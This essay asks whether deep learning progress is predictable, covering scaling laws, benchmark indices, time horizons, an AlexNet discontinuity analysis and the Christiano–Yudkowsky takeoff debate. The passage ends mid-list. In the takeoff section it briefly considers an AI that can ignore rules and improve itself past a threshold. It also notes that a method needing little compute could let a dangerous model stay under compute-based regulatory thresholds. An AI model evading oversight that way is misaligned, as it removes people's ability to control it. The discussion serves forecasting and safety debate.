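# Is deep learning's progress a predictable roadmap, or does it still turn on surprising breakthroughs?

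## What does it mean to say that AI progress is predictable?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that uses neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose numbers a computer adjusts by working through examples. Since about 2012 it has driven most of the field's advances, first in recognising images and speech, later in translation, and now in chatbots and programs that write software. Researchers made these advances by training larger networks on more data with more computing power, and by finding better ways to train them. Companies invest billions of dollars because they expect both to keep working.

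People disagree about how predictable AI progress is. Some point to trends that have continued smoothly for years, while others point to events that surprised most of the field, such as AlexNet, the network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. They disagree partly about the evidence, but much of the disagreement comes from using the word "predictable" for several different claims.

### How training works

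A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters. They start out random, so the first outputs are useless. The computer then runs examples through the network and measures how far each output is from the right answer. It works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, makes all those changes at once, and repeats the process a great many times.

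The examples are the data, and the compute is the number of arithmetic operations that the whole process takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Scale means the parameters, data and compute together. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Leading models of early 2025 trained on around 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). The largest training runs of that year probably passed 10^26 FLOP (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*). The three quantities have to grow together. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares them to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, where too little of one limits what the others can do.

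In pretraining, the first of a language model's two main training stages, the model practises predicting the next token of a large body of text or code. Nobody has to label anything, because the text itself contains the right answers. Researchers then measure the model's average error on text it has not seen, which they call the loss or log-perplexity. On a test set drawn from OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and a 2026 model scored about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct next token rose from about 37% to about 47%.

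In the reinforcement learning (RL) stage that follows, the model tries tasks, and training strengthens behaviour that led to good results. RL works best where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that RL has driven gains in coding and mathematics and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. This stage produces reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer.

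Those loss figures come from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In Pachocki's view, pretraining creates a model's latent abilities, and RL and other techniques then draw them out, though he concedes that newer methods can blur this distinction. He also acknowledges that loss alone can miss progress, because writing out a chain of thought makes a model drastically more capable without lowering its loss.

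### Measuring what models can do

Ordinary tests of ability, called benchmarks, are poor measures of long-run progress because models soon score near the maximum. Scores on one benchmark also do little to predict scores on another. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that someone who had followed speech-recognition scores up to 2013 might have estimated the 2015 scores, but could not have anticipated that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. Two newer measures try to avoid these problems.

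The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks into one score so that models from different years can be compared. Success on harder benchmarks earns more credit. The zero point is arbitrary (Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150), but a ten-point gap should mean the same difference in capability anywhere on the scale. The paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), found that estimated capability rises in a straight line over time, even though the method doesn't use dates or compute.

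A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives a model more than a hundred software tasks, fits a curve of its success rate against the time a human expert needs, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works alone, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports that the horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

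Two tenfold increases in an AI model's time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. So whether a trend looks steady depends partly on the unit used to plot it.

### Three claims that share a word

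The best-supported meaning of "predictable" is that researchers can forecast a model's performance from its scale. They forecast loss with a scaling law, a fitted formula that gives a model's loss as a function of its scale. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that such laws turn the building of large models from trial and error into "more of a predictable engineering process". However, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes attempts to extend these laws to particular tasks as substantially noisier and less reliable.

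Another claim is that each new idea is worth only a modest increase in compute, so missing one delays progress very little. Suppose the compute in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year. If the field overlooks a trick that would have halved the compute it needs, it reaches the same performance six months late. If the trick would have cut the compute a hundredfold, the delay is more than three years. The claim therefore depends on the size of that factor, which researchers call the compute-equivalent gain. People who expect it to be small often cite the "bitter lesson", the finding that AI has advanced mostly through more computing power and less through human breakthroughs. The lesson supports them less than it seems to, because somebody first has to find a method that can use the extra computing power. Caputo, who cites the lesson, also credits the leap in language models to the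 transformer, the network design that nearly all of them use.

The most ambitious claim is that people can name the coming steps in advance, as on a roadmap, including what has to be invented along the way. OpenAI reports strong progress toward a model that can do the work of an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This is a goal with a date, but it doesn't list the inventions needed to reach it.

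None of these claims implies the others. A scaling law describes one way of training and doesn't predict whether someone will find a much better one next year. Small ideas can add up to steady progress even if nobody can name the next one, much as an insurer can forecast the number of house fires in a city without knowing which houses will burn. Pachocki's essay contains a forecast from scale but no roadmap. Pachocki extrapolates OpenAI's loss to between 0.68 and 0.70 and expects "further transformative capabilities" there, but admits to not knowing what they will be.

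### Three ways to be surprised

Sometimes the measured trend changes. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) uses the losses OpenAI published for 13 of its models to show that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. About a year earlier, press reports and several prominent researchers had suggested that pretraining was nearing its limits. Raschka (2026) argues in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the new figures support the opposite view.

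In other cases the trend holds, but an ability appears at a level where nobody expected it. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, a version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model with 175 billion got 80%. They explain that any one task is a tiny part of what a model does, so performance on it can change quickly while the average changes slowly, just as daily weather is harder to predict than the seasonal average. Further along the trend, OpenAI's models also began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, a number no theory had predicted. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would fall where on OpenAI's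 chart.

In an invented example, a company sells a program that keeps small firms' accounts. The program's error rate per entry halves every year, and the company's engineers forecast it correctly each time. A typical customer has 200 entries a month and can send the accounts off unchecked only if all 200 are right.

| Year | Entries that are wrong | Chance that a whole month is right |
|---|---|---|
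| 1 | 4% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 1% | 13% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 37% |
| 5 | 0.25% | 61% |

For two years customers check everything and regard the program as a toy. By the fifth year most months need no correction, and firms stop hiring bookkeepers. Then the tax office, which had never been a customer, starts using the program to review ten years of old returns. Nothing in the engineers' chart was surprising. They could have calculated the last column in advance if they had thought to consider whole months, but they could not have predicted the tax office's use of the program from any chart of error rates.

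The last column also bears on a dispute about sudden abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Wei and colleagues described abilities in 2022 that appear only once a model passes a certain size, and that Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness may come from all-or-nothing scoring. With a score that gives partial credit, the jump becomes a gradual rise, as it does in the accounts example. But the customer needs the whole month to be right, so the partial-credit score helps the forecaster more than it helps the bookkeeper.

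A change of method is a different kind of surprise, because it can make the measure people had been tracking irrelevant. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little in loss. Someone who tracked only loss would have seen almost no progress in those years, even though RL and reasoning models transformed what OpenAI's products could do.

### Measuring a jump

A bend or a jump in a trend can at least be given a size. The research project AI Impacts, which looked for sudden progress in the history of technology, defines a discontinuity by the number of years of earlier progress that a development delivers at once:

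discontinuity in years = (new value − value expected from the trend) ÷ earlier progress per year

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a technology that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year. The trend predicts 610 units today, but a new development reaches 800. The extra 190 units equal 95 years of progress at the earlier rate, so this is a 95-year discontinuity. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of ten years or more substantial and one of a hundred years or more large. It reserves the word "robust" for clear breaks from a well-established trend, since it is unsurprising when a new point misses a line drawn through sparse or messy data.

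Where progress is exponential, the same calculation uses doublings. Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the time horizon of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, which had come out two months earlier. On METR's earlier chart, the horizon doubled about every four months, so this doubling represented four months of progress in two, a discontinuity of two months. Even that figure is uncertain, because METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. If GPT-5.2 is held at 6 hours, the newer model could be anywhere from three months behind the trend to a year ahead of it.

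AI Impacts chose its thresholds with slower technologies in mind. If time horizon doubles every four months, a ten-year discontinuity would be a billionfold jump. In deep learning, a jump of a year or two is already large, and a steeper slope can matter as much as a jump. On Cotra and Denain's fitted lines, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.12 in nine months at the new pace, which would have taken more than five years at the old pace. That puts OpenAI about four and a half years ahead of its earlier trend, although the gain was spread over several models.

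The definition also doesn't work for quantities that start at zero, such as an ability that no earlier model had. There is no earlier rate to divide by, so the formula returns infinity, and AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sets these cases aside.

### Why the answer matters for safety and regulation

The European Union's AI Act already relies on scale to predict what models can do. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its developer. Caputo argues that such rules work while scale drives ability, because regulators can track chips and energy and roughly anticipate what the next model will be able to do. They work less well if companies find another way to improve their models. Caputo was writing when gains from pretraining seemed to be stalling, and OpenAI's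 figures have since made that part of the essay out of date. The concern about new methods still applies, since a method that adds little compute but brings a large compute-equivalent gain could let a developer build a dangerous model while staying under any threshold measured in FLOP.

Safety work is hard to plan when loss is predictable but abilities are not, because developers know that the next model will be stronger but not what to test it for. Ganguli and colleagues warn that large models may show harmful abilities that smaller ones never did. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on levels of loss, alongside other measurements, that none of them will pass until they can monitor their models well enough. Such a limit doesn't require anyone to guess the next ability, but it would have done little to slow the arrival of reasoning models, which barely changed the loss.

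## Was AlexNet a break in the trend?

AlexNet is the standard example of a breakthrough in deep learning. Its error rate in the 2012 image-recognition contest was about ten percentage points below the runner-up's, and within two years nearly every competitor used the same kind of network. The contest was only two years old, so it is hard to establish whether AlexNet's score broke the trend. The change in what researchers worked on afterwards is much easier to see.

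### The ImageNet contest

The contest grew out of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began building at Princeton in 2007. Li's previous dataset had 9,000 images in 101 categories, and she meant the new one to cover nearly every kind of object people come across. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts that Li and a student, Jia Deng, first planned to hire undergraduates to check the images, but calculated that the work would take more than 18 years. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a service for hiring people online to do small tasks, cut that to two years. The finished collection had 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories. It attracted little attention when Li presented it in a conference poster in 2009.

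Li turned ImageNet into an annual contest in 2010 to generate interest. Entrants received about 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories, and their programs then had to label new photographs. A program could offer five labels for each photograph, and its top-5 error rate was the share of photographs for which none of the five was right. PASCAL VOC, the older contest on which Li's was modelled, used about 20,000 images and 20 categories in 2010.

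The winning entries in the first two years worked in two steps. One program computed features that researchers had designed by hand, such as the pattern of edges in each small patch of an image, and a second, much simpler program learned to sort images by those features. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the best error rates as 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. Li began to wonder whether the dataset was too hard for existing methods.

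### What AlexNet was

AlexNet was the 2012 ImageNet competition entry of Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto. It was a convolutional network, which passes small filters across the whole image, so a filter that responds to fur can detect it anywhere in the image. The network learned its filters and all its other weights from raw pixels, instead of using filters designed by hand.

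AlexNet had eight layers, five of them convolutional, and 60 million parameters. The team trained it on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once and that most buyers used for video games. The network didn't fit into the memory of one GPU, so half of it ran on each. Training took five to six days. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* calculates the compute by counting about a billion multiply-and-add steps per image, at two operations each, tripling that total to include the learning, and multiplying by 90 passes through 1.2 million images. The result is about 6.5 × 10^17 floating-point operations (FLOP). An ordinary processor of the time would have needed well over a month.

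In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton rank the design's features by importance and put the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, first. A ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves other inputs unchanged. In older networks, the neurons' outputs flattened out at extreme inputs, which slowed learning. On a set of small images, a network with ReLUs reached a 25% training error six times faster than the same network with the older neurons.

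Overfitting was the other big problem. A network with 60 million parameters can memorise its training photographs instead of learning what the objects look like. The team cut random 224-by-224-pixel squares out of each 256-by-256 photograph and mirrored some of them, which gave 2,048 slightly different versions of every image. They also used dropout, which Hinton's group had recently developed. Each time the network processes a training image, dropout switches off a random half of the neurons in certain layers, so no neuron can depend on particular others.

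The Toronto team's error rate was 16.4% when it used only the contest's training images and 15.3% when it added other ImageNet pictures. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team that used hand-designed features, had an error rate of 26.2%.

### How many years ahead of the trend?

AI Impacts used AlexNet as a case study in its investigation of discontinuities. *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* concludes that AlexNet was not a substantial discontinuity, meaning one of more than ten years.

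The best error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011. Another fall of the same size would have brought it to 23.4% in 2012. AlexNet's error rate was 16.4%, which is 7.0 points lower, or 2.9 years of further progress at the 2010–2011 rate.

AI Impacts doubts that error rates fall in a straight line, since cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% should be much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. It repeated the calculation using the logarithm of the error rate and again using one divided by the error rate. On both scales, the same drop in percentage points counts for more when the error rate is low. The table shows the unrounded results of all three calculations, and the last column gives the results for the entry that used additional images.

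| What is assumed to change steadily | Expected error in 2012 | Years ahead at 16.4% | Years ahead at 15.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 23.4% | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Logarithm of error rate | 23.6% | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| Reciprocal of error rate | 23.8% | 5.7 | 7.1 |

None of these calculations comes to ten years. But the trend consists of only one year's change between two winners, so a small difference in either score changes the answer a lot. If the 2011 winner had scored 27.2% instead of 25.8%, the first calculation would give almost ten years instead of three. AI Impacts acknowledges that the shape of the earlier curve is "entirely ambiguous".

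The 2011 improvement may also be partly an artefact of a change in the categories. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories that year because some, such as "New Zealand beach", didn't suit a new task that involved locating objects. They still consider the years comparable, since the contest stayed the same size. However, if the new categories were a little easier, underlying progress was slower than 2.4 points a year and AlexNet was further ahead than the table shows. Krizhevsky and colleagues also ran their network on the 2010 test images, which avoids this problem, and got 17.0% wrong, against 28.2% for that year's winner.

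The best of the other 2012 entries had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's. The established methods had thus improved by two points since 2010. At that pace, they would have needed almost ten more years to match AlexNet, or about 13 on the logarithmic scale and 17 on the reciprocal one. This is a slightly different question from the one AI Impacts asked, and the answer also rests on a handful of numbers. Still, reasonable calculations put AlexNet anywhere from 3 to 17 years ahead of the trend, so AI Impacts' negative finding is only weak evidence that progress was smooth.

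A more basic problem with using this test to judge AlexNet's importance is that it measures the size of a single improvement, but most of the change came afterwards.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
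| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The last two figures come from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which adds that the organisers retired this part of the contest after 2017 because it had served its purpose. The error rate fell by about 9% between 2010 and 2011, and by about 40% a year between 2012 and 2015. At the earlier pace, the field would have reached ResNet's score around 2033. On the logarithmic scale, AlexNet put image recognition four years ahead of its old trend in 2012, and by 2015 ResNet had put it 18 years ahead.

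Error rate may not be the best measure. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) compares programs with people instead. Five untrained volunteers had a median error rate of 19% on the task. AlexNet was the first contest entry to beat that, at least 14 years after the first serious attempts at image classification. Only three years later, ResNet beat a person who had studied the categories and got 5.1% wrong. Five volunteers are a very small sample, but by this measure too, rapid progress began with AlexNet.

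### Old parts in a new combination

Very little in AlexNet was new. Yann LeCun had developed convolutional networks about two decades earlier to read handwritten digits, and banks used them to process cheques. Understanding AI compares AlexNet with a network LeCun described in 1998, which had seven layers and 60,000 parameters. AlexNet had eight layers and a thousand times as many parameters, with few other differences in structure. In the 1990s LeCun didn't have the chips or enough labelled photographs to train a network that large.

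Others had already put convolutional networks on GPUs, too. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, published their results in February 2012, months before the ImageNet contest. Working at a Swiss laboratory, they averaged the outputs of several deep networks and set records on every benchmark they tried:

- On traffic signs, their system got 0.54% wrong. People made about twice as many errors, and the next-best program three times as many.
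- On Chinese handwriting, a single network learned 3,755 characters from almost 940,000 training images and got 6.5% wrong, against 10.0% for the best earlier method.
- On small colour photographs in ten categories, their error rate was 11.2%, and the previous record was 18.5%.

The last two results come close to what AlexNet did. One used about as many training images as ImageNet, and the other used photographs of ordinary objects. The remaining step was to do both at once, with much larger images. An AlexNet input contains about 65 times as many numbers as an image of one of the Chinese characters.

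Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led the Swiss group, thinks it deserves more of the credit. In the retrospective *2011*, Schmidhuber (2021) points out that the group's network, which he calls DanNet, won four contests between May 2011 and September 2012. He argues that ReLUs and dropout helped AlexNet but weren't essential, and that the only really important task was to make GPUs train known networks quickly. He has an obvious interest in this account, but the Swiss networks did win without ReLUs, and the 2011 GPU version was 60 times faster than an ordinary processor, whereas one from 2006 had been only four times faster.

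The AlexNet paper gives some support to both sides. In its tests, doubling the number of filters by adding the second GPU lowered the top-5 error by 1.2 points, damping neurons whose neighbours respond strongly lowered it by another 1.2, and changing how the network summarises neighbouring outputs lowered it by 0.3. Even if these gains add up, they account for only 2.7 points of a 9.8-point lead, so most of the lead must have come from training a large, deep network on a lot of data. But Krizhevsky and colleagues also say that they couldn't have experimented with networks of this size without ReLUs, and that without the cropped and mirrored images they would have had to make the network much smaller. If ReLUs made training six times faster here, as they did in the small test, a run of five or six days would have taken about a month without them, which is feasible once but makes it hard to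 develop a design.

How much of AlexNet's success came from a jump in compute depends on what it is compared with. Cireşan and colleagues estimate that an ordinary computer in 2011 was more than 60,000 times as fast as one from the early 1990s, and that GPUs added another factor of 50 to 100. Together, these gains gave researchers three to six million times as much compute for the same method. Vision researchers had used hardly any of that increase on convolutional networks for photographs before AlexNet, which used a large part of it at once.

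There was no such jump compared with the Swiss systems. Training one AlexNet took about 260 GPU-hours. The 25 networks for traffic signs took about 150, and the 35 networks for handwritten digits about 490, assuming that each ran on one card. The winning ImageNet entry averaged several networks and so took more GPU time, but not orders of magnitude more. Two laboratories were using similar methods and similar amounts of computing at the same time, so someone else would probably have produced a comparable result fairly soon if the Toronto team hadn't entered.

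The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy draws a similar conclusion in *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, which describes AlexNet as the "final assembly" of work by thousands of engineers who had made chips faster, hard drives bigger and image search possible. Karpathy sees no single eureka moment and finds it hard to name any one thing that would have brought AlexNet forward by ten years. This fits the idea that progress follows slow, measurable inputs. But someone tracking those inputs in 2010 would have struggled to predict which method would soon benefit from them.

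### What researchers expected, and what they did next

Most vision researchers didn't expect neural networks to win. Li later described the common view of them as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes a passage by LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on deep learning, saying that mainstream researchers had largely forsaken convolutional networks before 2012. The people who turned out to be right may remember the opposition as stronger than it was. The list of contest entries is better evidence. No team entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011, and only one of six did in 2012.

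Investors hadn't expected it either. In 2006, Nvidia released CUDA, software that lets GPUs do general calculations. Downloads peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years. According to Understanding AI, Hinton told about a thousand machine-learning researchers at a 2009 conference to buy Nvidia's cards, then asked the company for a free one, and Nvidia refused.

The field then moved to deep convolutional networks within a year. Russakovsky and colleagues count 24 teams in the 2013 contest, more than in the previous three years combined, most of which used these networks. Nine teams beat AlexNet's 16.4% error rate. The University of Amsterdam's team went from 29.6% to 14.3% in one year, and Oxford's from 27.0% to 15.2%. The Toronto team had helped by publishing its GPU code, which gave others a working system to start from. In 2014, almost all of the 36 teams used convolutional networks.

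Within months of the contest, Google paid $44 million for a company consisting of Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever. Hinton stayed at Google for a decade, and Sutskever left after a few years to help found OpenAI. Nvidia's market value rose from less than $10 billion in 2012 to more than $3 trillion by 2024, mainly because of demand for chips to train neural networks.

Not everyone took AlexNet as a sign that AI was about to advance quickly. *The state of Computer Vision and AI* (Karpathy, 2012), posted on 22 October 2012, the month Krizhevsky presented the results, said the field was "really, really far away" from its goal. The post listed what a computer would have to know to understand a photograph of Barack Obama and several other people in a hallway with mirrors. Labelling the main object in a photograph was much easier. A researcher could therefore accept that neural networks had won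 the contest without knowing how far the same approach would go.

The AlexNet paper contains a better forecast. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that their experiments suggested they could improve their results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". They gave no formula or dates, and later winners also needed new designs. But they predicted progress from scale several years before anyone fitted scaling laws to language models, and they were right about the direction.

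### Can a prototype breakthrough happen again?

AlexNet was a prototype breakthrough, meaning a first working demonstration that persuades a field to put its effort into an approach. DanNet worked earlier and beat human performance on traffic signs, but it doesn't meet this definition because it didn't persuade most of the field. A year later, five of the six ImageNet teams were still using hand-designed features. They may have regarded signs and handwriting as special cases. AlexNet's result was difficult to dismiss because the field already considered ImageNet a hard test, every team had the same data, and AlexNet won by a large margin.

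A prototype breakthrough can therefore improve results only modestly and still change the trend. The prototype is often crude, and its main effect is to get many more people working to improve the approach. They find the easy improvements quickly because few people have looked for them before. That would explain why the error rate fell much faster after 2012.

AlexNet's success looks hard to repeat with an approach that companies already fund heavily. Two students and their professor could overtake the field with two gaming graphics cards because researchers had left two decades of hardware progress unused. The largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than 150 million times as much compute as AlexNet. Companies now use new chips almost as soon as they can get them, so a newcomer can't win just by training the usual kind of model on a scale nobody has tried.

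A large budget doesn't rule out neglected ideas, though. Most of the money goes to variations on one approach, and a method outside it may get as little attention as convolutional networks did in 2010. Understanding AI warns that faith in scaling could become the kind of conventional wisdom that AlexNet overturned. It also said scaling might lose momentum within a few years. So far, OpenAI's loss figures for 2026 suggest otherwise, but a better approach could exist even if scaling keeps working. Hand-designed features were still improving slowly when AlexNet beat them.

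If a neglected method works, the effects could come sooner than they did after 2012. Vision researchers then had to buy GPUs, learn to program them and hire people who understood neural networks. A large AI company already has the chips and staff, and could give a promising prototype thousands of times more compute within months. Reasoning models may be a later example of such a prototype, and they came from inside the industry. Forecasters could try to spot the next one early by looking for methods that win small contests by wide margins, as DanNet did in 2011, although many methods that do well on small problems never succeed on larger ones.

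## Why do some people expect smooth progress and others expect jumps?

AlexNet fits two opposite expectations. Researchers had neglected a good method for two decades. Companies with billions of dollars at stake may not repeat that mistake, or fields may overlook good methods all the time, even when there is a lot of money at stake. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, leans towards the first view, and Eliezer Yudkowsky holds the second. In a series of online conversations in September 2021, they debated "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one, but many of their arguments are about how technology improves in general.

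### Christiano's case for smooth progress

In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", discussed in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano expects that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that changes the world almost as much. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier, half the money would probably have paid for an AI that could transform the economy. Whoever built that AI would have had six months of enormous profits, so somebody should have built it already, leaving only a small step to the more powerful one.

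The argument assumes that people are already looking for profit in the right place. Christiano accepts that large gains are possible where few people have tried, such as when a large laboratory takes up a task on which a single programmer holds the record. But he thinks the leading projects in a crowded field have already found the easy improvements. One team's system may fail until the team learns a missing trick, but the best system in the field already uses it.

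In a later conversation, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky describe this as a disagreement about whether advanced AI will be more like an innovation or an industry. Christiano thinks innovations rarely have large effects at first, because they start small and come to resemble an industry as they grow. He thought that by 2021 deep learning was a typical industry. Prototypes such as AlexNet had changed people's minds quickly, but newer ideas helped about as much as a modest increase in model size, and big surprises were becoming rarer. He saw a roadmap emerging, though a less clear one than the semiconductor industry's. Yudkowsky replied that he saw no roadmap to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.

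Smooth progress can still be so fast that people have little time to react. Christiano sketches a case in which AI's output doubles in a year while people do the research, then in six months once AI takes over, then in three. If the intervals kept halving, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into a single year, though some resource would run out first.

### The forecast about world output

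Christiano made his view testable by predicting that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and in eight years before it doubles in two. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, output currently doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. The forecast therefore rules out a jump from ordinary growth to 100% without several years of very fast growth in between. Alexander reports that Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

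Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, but the label is relative. AI Impacts cites older definitions from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a moderate one months or years. AI Impacts also compared Christiano's criterion with economic history and dated the precedents for such an abrupt acceleration to between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around when farming began. Estimates of world output for that period are very rough, so they are weak evidence that another will happen.

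Yudkowsky objects that output depends on what people allow AI to do. He points out that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day but need years to get permission to sell it. In his view, governments might still be deciding whether to allow self-driving cars when a far more powerful AI arrives. He expects growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI can ignore the rules, which he thinks would be a catastrophe. Christiano and Ajeya Cotra answered that chip-making, manufacturing and logistics face fewer such obstacles and could grow very quickly.

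This makes the forecast an imperfect test of whether the technology itself improves smoothly. If output jumped without warning, AI might have improved suddenly, or it might have improved steadily for years while regulators and cautious firms kept it out of the economy.

### Yudkowsky's case for jumps

Yudkowsky accepts that every invention has precursors, but he argues that a precursor can contain 95% of the technology and have almost none of the effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but none flew 80% as well. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, the same pile of uranium and graphite was very close to sustaining one.

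The reactor also illustrates how a small change in a cause can produce a huge change in the result. When a neutron splits an atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and the multiplication factor is the average number of those that split another atom. Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss factors of 0.999 and 1.001. After 10,000 rounds of splitting, a reaction with the lower factor shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size, while one with the higher factor grows to about 22,000 times its original size. Yudkowsky expects AI that improves AI to have a similar threshold. Christiano expects a mediocre self-improver to come years before a great one, whereas Yudkowsky thinks the gap could be a month or even an hour. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that AI research has such a threshold.

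He also distrusts smooth graphs, because people often choose the measure after they know what happened. Alexander illustrates the point with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a paper in a minor journal, but its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. Later, somebody identifies the right measure and finds that the rate of progress never changed. As with the accounting program, a forecaster would have needed to know in advance which measure to follow and which value would matter.

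Yudkowsky's favourite historical example of a jump is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Alexander notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for scientific ability. An ability that hasn't been selected for can change abruptly once something starts to favour it. Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products for years without a sales department and then opens one. But AI companies try to make their systems useful from the start.

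Yudkowsky's point is that the human design was possible at all. A fairly small number of genetic changes produced a mind that could handle a great many tasks its ancestors had never faced, so AI researchers might find a similar change. Christiano's answer still weakens the analogy, because his explanation for why the human case was so abrupt doesn't apply to AI companies. Alexander ended up thinking that the example deserves little weight. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's answer, but its author moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

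Yudkowsky's argument about investment applies more directly to deep learning. He borrows the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", an important truth that people could discover but few know. On his reading, Christiano's view rules out such secrets about AGI, and implies that nobody could spend a billion dollars on the crucial approach before somebody else had spent a hundred million on it. Yudkowsky thinks such jumps in investment happen quite often, because money spent on a broad field can miss the part that turns out to matter. When the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, many people were spending money on better ways to travel, but very little of that money went to powered flight.

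### AlphaGo as a test case

Both men used AlphaGo as evidence. This program from the AI company DeepMind beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. Yudkowsky said AlphaGo contained little new compared with earlier AI but still broke the trend in playing strength. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating the break and tried to measure it with colleagues.

Go players measure a gap in strength in stones, the number of extra moves the weaker player needs for an even game. Christiano estimated that programs gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. The version of AlphaGo that beat a European professional in 2015 was four or five stones stronger than the best program of about four years earlier, and extra computing power during play explained one of those stones. By this measure, AlphaGo was close to the trend. AlphaZero, DeepMind's later system, gained about eight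 more stones, and Christiano at first put it about six years ahead of the trend.

Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had picked stones in hindsight because they made progress look predictable, and he suggested Elo ratings instead. Elo ratings turn differences in strength into chances of winning. A lead of 230 points, which DeepMind treated as one stone, means the stronger player should win about 79% of games. Christiano redid the calculation:

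- Programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year.
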